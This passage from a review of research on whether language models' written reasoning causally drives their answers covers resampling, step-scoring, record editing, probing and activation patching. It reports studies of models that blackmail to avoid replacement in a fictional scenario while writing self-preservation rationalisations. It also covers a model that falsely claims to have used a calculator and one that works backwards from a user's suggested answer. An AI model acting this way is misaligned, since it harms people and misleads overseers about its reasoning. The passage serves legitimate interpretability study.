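A sentence's importance is zero when the distributions of answers with and without it are identical, and grows as they move apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers 19 in 80% of the runs with sentence 13 and 20 in the rest, and that without the sentence it answers 19 in 30% of runs and 20 in 70%. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. Each distribution comes from many random continuations, so ordinary variation between runs affects the result much less than in a test that compares one text with another.

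In the actual experiment, accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13. Truncating the reasoning didn't show this rise, because a model that must answer right after deciding to convert the number hasn't yet done the conversion.

Resampling also shows how one step affects later steps, because each run contains a complete text. Bogdan and colleagues pick a later sentence and compare how often a sentence with nearly the same meaning appears in the two groups:

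effect of sentence i on a later sentence = P(later sentence appears | sentence i kept) − P(later sentence appears | sentence i replaced)

If the later sentence giving the decimal value, 419,430, appeared in 90% of the runs with sentence 13 and 20% of the runs without it, the effect would be 0.7. A negative effect would mean that sentence 13 makes the later sentence less likely.

This is a total effect, which includes any influence that passes through the sentences in between. To estimate direct effects, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary-digit problem, the strongest links connected the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the statement that 19 and 20 conflict, and that statement to the explanation of the mistake. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation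 of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different effects and blocking attention creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training.

Truncation and resampling also give different results about which kinds of sentence matter. Calculations affected the answer most under truncation, whereas under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a plan can determine which calculations follow.

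A calculation can affect the final answer even if deleting it leaves that answer unchanged. If someone deletes 204 + 400 = 604 and the model writes it again in the next sentence, the answer stays the same because the step is back in the text. Deleting a step and resampling the rest measures whether it mattered that the model wrote the step at that point. Replacing the number with a wrong one tests whether the model uses it.

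### Steps that come back

In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up study, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled from any point where a sentence with the same meaning as the removed one appeared. They counted how many rounds it took to keep the idea out of the text, then compared the answers from texts where it was entirely absent with those from texts that contained it.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which reasoning models threaten to expose a person's affair. The models wrote sentences about their own survival, such as one declaring that it takes precedence over other ethical considerations. These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail (the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail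 had more effect. Ordinary resampling had shown all kinds of sentence to be about equally important, so removing the sentences that returned changed the result.

This is evidence that the stated motive was a rationalisation, at least in the sense that the models would have acted the same way without writing it. A self-preservation motive could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

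Macar and colleagues also used resampling to trace how an unmentioned hint changes the reasoning. They took 40 multiple-choice questions where a remark about a professor's opinion made the model choose the suggested wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a reasoning text that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that text, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

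Transplanting more of the text made the model give the suggested answer more often, usually with a gradual rise and no jump at any one sentence. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait", its usual sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. So the hint affected the answer through many small choices about what to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. In such a text, the steps together can have a large effect on the answer even though no single step does.

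Resampling a single text of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each sentence, requires generating about 14,400 new continuations. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It estimates how each unit of text affects the probability of what comes later, using a number of forward passes that grows only in proportion to the number of units.

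### Necessity and sufficiency of a step

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, by Zhao, Sun and colleagues, deals with redundant steps by measuring a step's effect both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered, then combining the results into one score. The researchers cut the text after the step, add the words "The final result is" and read off the model's probability for its original answer. They alter numbers by up to three in either direction, and drop steps that contain no numbers.

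Let y\* be the answer the model gave after its full text, C the earlier steps and s the step under test, and let C′ and s′ be the altered versions. The question is present throughout. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of two effects:

necessity effect = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

sufficiency effect = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

TTS(s) = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

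The second step of 204 + 443 is 604 + 40 = 644. Suppose the model gives 647 the following invented probabilities.

| First step | Second step | Probability of 647 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.95 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.90 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.80 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.25 |

The necessity effect is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, because the model can work out the sum from the first step when the second is wrong. The sufficiency effect is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, because a correct second step largely makes up for a wrong first one. The score is ½ × (0.05 + 0.55) = 0.30. A test that altered only the second step would have found an effect of 0.05 and made the step look almost irrelevant to the answer.

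The score uses absolute values because it is meant to measure the size of a step's effect in either direction. A wrong step, for example, can lower the probability of the model's final answer.

Yu and colleagues also use the words "sufficiency" and "necessity", but for different quantities. Their sufficiency is the probability that supplying the whole reasoning text would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They measure a step's necessity by replacing it and regenerating everything after it, so the measure includes effects that pass through later steps. The earlier steps always stay intact, so the redundant step in the table would get a low score.

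Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it changes the answer's probability by half a percentage point or less on average. By this standard, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH competition problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, the opposite of what Lanham's comparison of sizes would suggest, though the trend was not smooth.

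Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which a reader would be most likely to take seriously, but some were checks. In one trigonometry problem, Nemotron3-Nano derived the answer cot x and then verified it with another calculation. Altering the numbers in that verification changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. Later steps tended to score higher, but high-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed together, so a reader couldn't skip to the ones that mattered.

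To test the score, the researchers deleted steps and gave the shortened texts back to Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the model's accuracy on MATH, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened texts. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but by these figures it is one third.

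The pruning test supports the ranking of steps, since a meaningless score would not separate dispensable steps from the others. It doesn't show that all the low-scoring steps were fully decorative. The score is based on an answer elicited immediately after the step, so it misses any effect the step would have had on later text. For this reason, the decision to convert 66666 to decimal could score close to zero even though it led the model to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't capture every causal path.

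Small effects can also add up. If a text has 100 steps and each raises the probability of the answer by 0.4 percentage points, every step falls below the threshold, but together they raise the probability by 40 points. The gradual influence of the professor's hint suggests that real texts can work this way.

### Edits that imply one right answer

In most of these tests, any change in the answer counts as an effect. This can mislead, because an edit may change the answer merely by disrupting the model. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to change in the way the altered text implies, so the experimenter has to know in advance what the new answer should be.

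*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether changing a written step changes the answer, using chains of made-up facts. Each prompt lists facts about invented names, and the model has to follow two to six links, writing down the name it reaches each time. The researchers replaced one of these names with another whose links were also in the prompt, cut the text off there and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B reached the predicted new answer in 88.2% of 873 cases and Qwen3-1.7B in 67.6%, so the larger model followed its text more reliably in this task. The task favours dependence on the text, because the model has no prior knowledge of the names and has to look up each link.

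In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of certainty in four more realistic tasks. In each, the model first writes a structured record, and a fixed rule then determines the decision from that record. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight items true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true items. If the only true items are worth 2 and 3 points, the grade is 5. Changing a false 3-point item to true must raise the grade to 8.

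The researchers first checked whether a model's decision matched its record. They then edited the record, showed it to the model with the original question, and checked whether the new decision matched the edited version. The table gives averages over all twelve models, which had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model writes first | Decision matches the original record | Decision matches both before and after the edit | Gap |
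|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | Rubric of true or false items | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact (checking statements against tables) | Database query | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Value of each variable, step by step | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues report averages across the eleven smaller models of about 0.72 for agreement with the original checklist and 0.49 for following an edited one. About a third of the decisions that agreed with the original checklist failed to follow an edited one. Anyone who only compared the checklists with the verdicts would have seen good agreement and could easily have concluded that the verdicts depended on the checklists.

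The small gap on TabFact isn't good news, because most decisions there didn't match the model's own query in the first place.

The largest gap for a single model came from the code traces. Qwen3-235B's predicted output matched its own trace 74% of the time, but it matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model therefore followed the edit in only about 22% of the cases where its output had originally matched. The function and its input were still in the prompt, so a capable model could recompute the output without the trace. Doing so bypasses the trace, though in this setting it also gives the program's true output.

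The pattern across tasks supports that explanation. On AVeriTeC, the models averaged 82% accuracy without any checklist, so they often had another way to reach the verdict. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up particular weights, accuracy was only 27% without the rubric, and the strongest models had small gaps, of 0.06 to 0.13. The effect of model size therefore seems to depend on whether the model needs the record or can work around it. All of these results come from models answering without long reasoning, since the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

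Most models followed edits that corrupted a correct record more often than edits that corrected a wrong one, especially in grading and table-checking. This is a problem for the main practical use of such records, which is letting a doctor or teacher fix a mistake to get a better decision. But the researchers could correct a record only where the model had got it wrong, and those questions are probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

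### Getting the decision to follow the record

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies, and the most effective was to have an external tool make the final decision. The model passes its record to the tool, which applies the rule and returns the result. The gap fell below 0.03 in most of the combinations of model and task they tested. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble copying the rubric into the tool. Gemma-2 2B, for example, still had a gap of 0.26 in grading.

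They infer from this that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, for example in adding up the weights. For the code traces, they conclude instead that the larger models had been bypassing the record. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the question. The design's clear advantage is that the decision now depends on whatever the model passes to the tool, but this doesn't guarantee anything about how the model produced the record. A model could still settle on a verdict first and then fill in a checklist to match.

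With the other two remedies, the model still made the decision. One was a stronger instruction to treat the record as the ultimate truth, with a warning that someone might have edited it. The other was preference training on pairs of responses to an edited record, where the preferred response followed the edit and the rejected one kept the old decision. The table shows how often the decision matched the record both before and after the edit.

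| Model and task | Ordinary prompt | Strongest instruction | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grading | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, tables | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grading | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact-checking | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tables | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
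| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The instruction helped in some cases and hurt in others. Preference training improved seven of the eight results, though several of the gains were small. The exception was Qwen3-8B on fact-checking. Among verdicts that agreed with the model's original checklist, the share that also followed an edit to it fell from about 43% to 31%, even though training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and agreement between the verdict and the checklist from 72% to 93%.

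## What do internal activations show about when the answer is settled?

After preference training, Qwen3-8B's fact-checking verdicts matched its own checklists more often, but changed to match edited checklists less often. The model may have been reaching its verdict before it filled in the checklist. Editing the text can't settle this, because it only shows how the answer responds to different words. To find out what the network had already computed when it wrote the text, researchers examine its hidden states and test their findings by changing those states.

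### Reading a hidden state and changing it

To look for an early answer to 204 + 443, researchers could run a model on thousands of sums, save the hidden state at the last token of each question, and train a probe to predict the first digit of the answer. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a constant for each digit:

scores = Wh + b

The digit with the highest score is the prediction. Researchers often keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might find 204 and 443 in the state and add them itself. Its success would then not show whether the model had added them.

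If the probe works on new sums, the state contains information about the answer. The model may still copy 647 from its last written line without using that information. To find out whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model works out 204 + 443 in one run and 304 + 443 in another, and its first written steps are 604 and 704. The experimenter saves the hidden states computed at 704 and inserts them at 604 in the first run, leaving the text unchanged. If the next line is 744, the model took the number from those states. Another technique, steering, adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, for example one that points from "no" answers towards "yes" answers.

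The presence of a feature in a model's hidden states is a poor guide to whether the model uses it to produce the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' hidden states when answering directly and after reasoning. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. Many of the same features were active in both conditions. The researchers then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

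In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run whose prompt contained worked solutions into a run whose prompt had none. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the experiment tests the influence of the worked examples more than that of written reasoning.

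Probes can still detect information that the text does not reveal. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve without writing out their reasoning. Probes on the activations at a step predicted with at least 80% accuracy whether that step was important or removable, before the model had written the steps that would build on it. A strong language model judging the same steps from the text reached at most 60%. But a probe can't establish that the model uses this information when it writes the next step. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, but that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering the reasoning.

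### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for early answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All the questions had two options, which amount to "yes" and "no". The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the hidden state at the final colon, where the model has processed the question but written nothing. Using 500 questions per task, they built a probe from the difference between two averages:

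w = mean state before a "yes" answer − mean state before a "no" answer

A new question gets a high score if its hidden state points in a similar direction to w. The measure of success is the AUC on 500 further questions, which is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Accuracies in the table are averages over the five models, and the last column gives the range.

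| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does a statement fit a set of premises? | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

The models were right about anachronisms only around 80% of the time, so a probe that tracked the correct answer would have scored well below 0.99. This probe seems to have tracked the models' own answers, including their mistakes.

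Cox and colleagues observe that the probes did worst on the logic task, where written reasoning helped most. The link is weaker than this suggests, because written reasoning helped almost as much on the sport task, where the probes did much better. Within the logic task, Gemma 2 9B had the best probe even though it gained the most from written reasoning (its accuracy rose from 65% to 90%). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst probe.

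To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and chose the sign of α to push towards the wrong answer. This changed more than half of the answers. Steering could do this just by damaging the model's reasoning, because a model that guesses between two options is wrong half the time. So the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it. With these, the rate of changed answers levelled off at around 50%, and w changed more answers in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random vectors disturbed less.

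Some of the steered models wrote true premises and then drew the wrong conclusion. Gemma 2 2B, for example, wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. Others invented a premise to fit the new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was told that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, and wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel. In a sample of 200 changed answers, a judge model found that 20% drew a wrong conclusion from true premises and 24% invented a premise to fit the answer. Another 54% had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

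In the cases with true premises, the model seems to have bypassed its written reasoning, since the answer changed without any support from the text. But the researchers also added the vector at the answer tokens, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this, and leave open whether steering edits an early decision. The experiment shows that a direction available before the reasoning can change the answer, but not how much an early answer normally influences the final one.

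Another of their tests suggests that an answer is not necessarily final just because a probe can read it in advance. The researchers replaced a correct reasoning text with one that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the five models changed their answers in 52–78% of cases. Replacing the text with an ellipsis changed only 2–14% of answers. The models therefore rarely needed the text on this task, but they often followed it when it implied the opposite answer.

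The researchers also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Probes on this model did much worse, except on anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even there, steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has made the answers of such models depend more on the text they write. It is also possible that this steering method doesn't work well on GPT-OSS-20B.

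### Sums worked out during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found nearly the opposite in arithmetic. They gave nine models problems using only single-digit values, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the solution. For this example, the models would copy both equations, write B = 5, copy the equation for A again, rewrite it as A = 1 + 5 and finish with A = 6.

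The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested each one on 2,000 others. The table shows the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B on the longest type of problem, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2.

| Variable | Additions or subtractions needed | Before the text | During the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
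| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

An accuracy of 18% may be no better than guessing, because some digits come up more often than others. Accuracy for each variable rose only a few tokens before the model wrote its value. All nine models showed the same pattern on the two-step problems, where no probe read the final answer with more than 26% accuracy before the model began writing.

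To see which states the model used, the researchers took pairs of two-step problems and patched states from one problem into the other, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the written text fixed and let the model produce only the next number. A patch succeeded if that number was correct for the problem the states came from. Patching the recent written lines often succeeded, while patching the question had little effect. Each number depended mainly on its own line and on the latest line that supplied a value it needed. For example, the answer 6 depended on A = 1 + 5, the 5 in that line depended on B = 5, and the 5 in B = 5 depended on B = 2 + 3.

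This test can miss some of the question's influence on the final answer. Suppose the question is A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, and the experimenter patches only the second equation, using states from the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4. A model that worked directly from the question would then get 2 + 6 = 8. The other problem's answer is 7, so the patch would count as a failure even though it had changed the answer from 6 to 8.

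The result for B is more convincing because a single equation in the question contains everything needed to compute B. Patching that equation had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B wrote, and only a weak effect in most models from other families. Yet a probe could read B from the question's states about half the time, so some of the information was there early but the model hardly used it.

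### Recall and calculation

Kudo and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the choice of tasks. Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible mostly takes facts and common sense, which a network can recall in one pass. Only the logic task requires working something out from the prompt, as arithmetic does, and the probes did worst on that task.

This is probably most of the explanation, but the arithmetic may have been possible in a single pass. Two additions of single digits are a short calculation for a network with dozens of layers. The models may have done it later only because the examples in the prompt showed where each value would come up. In problems with an extra equation that the answer didn't need, no probe read the extra variable's value with more than 44% accuracy at any point. So when a model calculates something may depend on where the text will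 use the result, as well as on how hard the calculation is.

The experiments also differ in whether they held the reasoning text fixed. Cox and colleagues let the model write new text under steering, so an early answer could influence the final answer through that text. Kudo and colleagues fixed the text, which isolates its effect on the answer. They deliberately did not examine whether the model's internal state before the text shapes what it writes.

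Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested the same models on both kinds of question. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each reasoning text, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

- A probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Ordinary linear probes, which use the state at a single token, had performed near chance.
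- The model itself had to stop and answer.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text and reported which answer it had indicated, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and rose gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that the two rose together. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the contrast between the benchmarks was weaker. When the researchers stopped the text as soon as the probe was confident, accuracy stayed about the same, and the models wrote as much as 80% less on MMLU and as much as 30% less on GPQA-Diamond.

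Boppana and colleagues call text performative when the model keeps reasoning without revealing an answer in which it is already confident. This delay alone is weak evidence of pretence, because working usually comes before an answer, and a monitor that reads the text can't report an answer the text hasn't reached. Some of the text also seems to reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the confidence of a probe reading the model's activations shifted a lot, although results were mixed on whether the two happened at the same moment.

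Model size also mattered. On MMLU, probes could read the final answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy began near chance. The larger model probably knows more of the facts that MMLU tests, so it can recall some answers that smaller models have to reason out.

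### Three calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes and patches test for information that the experimenter already has in mind. An attribution graph instead maps the calculation that leads to a particular token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The graph for a given prompt has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature influences another. The researchers removed the nodes that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning.

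In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. Because the replacement model only approximates the original, the researchers checked the graph by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model got from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single forward pass, so a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down.

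The researchers then examined three written calculations.

- **Real calculation.** Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64, and the graph agreed with the text.
- **Invented calculation.** Asked for the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The model seems to have guessed, although the graph could have missed something.
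- **Working backwards.** The model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. In the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. As the graphs predict, when the user suggested a different answer, the backwards calculation always ended at that answer, while the square root of 64 stayed 8.

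The third case also shows that editing the text can fail to reveal where a written number came from. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so the model may well have used the written 0.8 to get its answer. If an experimenter had changed it to 0.6 and the model had answered 3, the step would have passed the test, but a reader would still be wrong about where 0.8 came from.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples to show that such mechanisms exist, and they make no claim about how common they are. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. Finally, the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, an advantage that someone checking an unfamiliar text would lack.

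### Patching a step while the words stay the same

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patching to test a larger number of written steps, on the same chains of made-up facts as in their text-editing test. Suppose the second step in one chain names "Grunkum". The researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that this step would produce a different name, ran the model, and saved the hidden states at the new name. They then inserted those states in the original run where the model had written "Grunkum", without changing the word itself. If the model used the patched states, it should continue from the new name and reach an answer that the researchers knew in advance.

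The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The patches are at layer 8 of 36, the main layer in the study.

| Intervention | Answer moved to the predicted name |
|---|---|
| Change the written name | 88.2% |
| Patch the states at the written name | 76.9% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt, then rewrite the text | 83% |
| Patch the same states in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch in a name from a different problem | 1–15% |
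| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The last four rows are controls. Patching the fact in the prompt shows roughly the most that patching could achieve, since the model then writes its whole text from the altered fact. Patching a written step achieved about 93% of that maximum by these figures, although the paper gives 96%. Patching at a random position checks whether the inserted states have the same effect wherever they are. The name from a different problem doesn't appear in the prompt, so a high rate there would mean that patching forces the model to output any name that is inserted. Patching after the answer can't have any effect unless the procedure has a mistake.

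Patching had an effect in the early and middle layers but none by layer 20. The researchers infer that later tokens get information from a step in the earlier layers, after which the step's states in the upper layers no longer matter.

When the researchers ran both tests on the same steps, 111 steps changed the answer only when their text was edited, and 14 only when they were patched. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps. The gap between the two tests was widest on the shortest chains, at 20.2 percentage points for chains with two links, compared with 6.6 for those with six.

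Part of the gap may arise because patching is a weaker intervention than changing a word. A changed word enters the network at the first layer and affects every layer above it. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The inserted states also had to be cut short when the two names had different numbers of tokens. Even the patch to the underlying fact reached only 83%, so a perfectly faithful step might not have scored 100%. It seems safest to treat 76.9% and 88.2% as two estimates that err in different directions.

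Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps than Qwen3-4B did. Patching changed the smaller model's answer to the predicted name in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% on chains of two links to 29.7% on chains of six. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

The smaller model's decline need not contradict Jia and Mu's finding that models follow planted errors more often on harder tasks, because a longer chain adds lookups without making each one harder. The model therefore has no greater need for any one written step, which fits the flat result for the larger model. But in a longer chain, the model must get more lookups right after the patch. If it takes up the new name and then makes a mistake, the trial counts as a failure, just as if it had ignored the step.

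The text-editing results partly support this reading. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher with text editing than with patching across chain lengths. On chains of six links, it was therefore also below 50% with text editing, even though the new name appeared in the text. The researchers conclude that the weaker model's steps become decorative as chains get longer. Part of the decline could instead come from the model's difficulty in finishing a long chain from an altered step.

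## Can the tests themselves mislead?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane got different results from editing and patching the same written steps, so at least one method must give wrong results for some of them. An experiment can miss a step that the model uses, or make a step that the model normally ignores look important. Either error can happen because the network responds to the change itself.

### Three sources for one number

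Suppose a model is adding 204 and 443 and has written "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 =". To continue with 644, it needs the value 604, which it can get from the end of the first sum, from the copy at the start of the second, or by adding 204 and 400 again. If any one of these sources is enough, the result is overdetermined, and changing just one source has no effect. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that none matters, although the model would fail if all three were removed.

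*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) handles the problem with a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the probability that the model writes 644 when only the sources in the set S are intact. In this example, v is 0 with no sources and 1 with one or more. The method starts with no sources, restores them one at a time, and credits each with the rise in v when it returns, averaged over all possible orders. The first source to return raises v from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each of the three sources comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 2/6 = 1/3 of the credit.

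The general formula for the credit of source j, its Shapley value, is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out j

where n is the number of sources. The usual test, which changes one source and leaves the rest alone, measures a single term of this sum, and here that term is 1 − 1 = 0. Gao describes a slightly different case, in which the model takes a vote among three values and writes the most common one. The second correct value to return then settles the vote, and each value is second in two of the six orders, so the credit is again one third each.

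Gao computed these values for the numbers in one worked example and found that credit was more spread out in more capable models. The average entropy was 0.80 for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 equally important sources per number. One example is too few to establish a trend. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with every added source, and 20 sources already give over a million. It also replaces numbers with underscores, which may make the model behave unusually.

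Redundancy can explain a puzzling result from the same study. Gao changed one number in GPT-4's reasoning on GSM8K word problems by up to three and let the model rewrite the rest. GPT-4 still got the right answer on 68% of the problems it had originally solved, and on 65% of the problems it couldn't solve without reasoning text. It needed the text for those problems but usually didn't need any particular number, probably because it could recompute the changed number from the numbers around it. A reader of the post suggested that the model treats the altered number as a typo and continues with the one it expected.

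### Errors that look like errors

If models do treat edits as typos, the result of a test should depend on how suspicious the edit looks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) found this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three recovered from a planted error more often when the number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. They also recovered more often when the researchers had replaced ten earlier characters with random ones, which made the whole text look unreliable. Jia and Mu found that error size hardly mattered for Gemma-2-9B, so the effect may not extend to smaller models.

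Yee and colleagues also varied where GPT-4 could find the correct value. It recovered from errors most often when it could copy the correct number from earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. The same model can therefore seem more or less dependent on its steps based on how many copies of a number the experimenter changes.

The researchers sorted the recoveries by hand into those where the model pointed out the error and those where it silently returned to the right answer. Larger errors made GPT-4 point out the problem more often and recover silently less often. In the other two models, larger errors mainly increased silent recovery, a difference that a single recovery rate would hide.

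Networks can also compensate internally. Kang and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 small that found backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Other researchers named a more general version the Hydra effect. This self-repair differs from overdetermination, where several routes are active at once, because the damage brings in a route that the undisturbed model was not using. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of thinking a part matters when it normally has no influence, because changing it can activate a dormant route and alter the output.

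### Schrödinger's CoT

Kang and colleagues looked for similar effects in written steps. They put 256 three-digit additions into the same wording, changed a digit in one number of GPT-OSS-20B's working, and checked which number the model produced next. For 111 + 435, for example, the working contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". If the second 511 is changed to 611, a model that uses it should write 641. Averaged over five steps, the model produced the number that followed from the changed digit 39.3% of the time.

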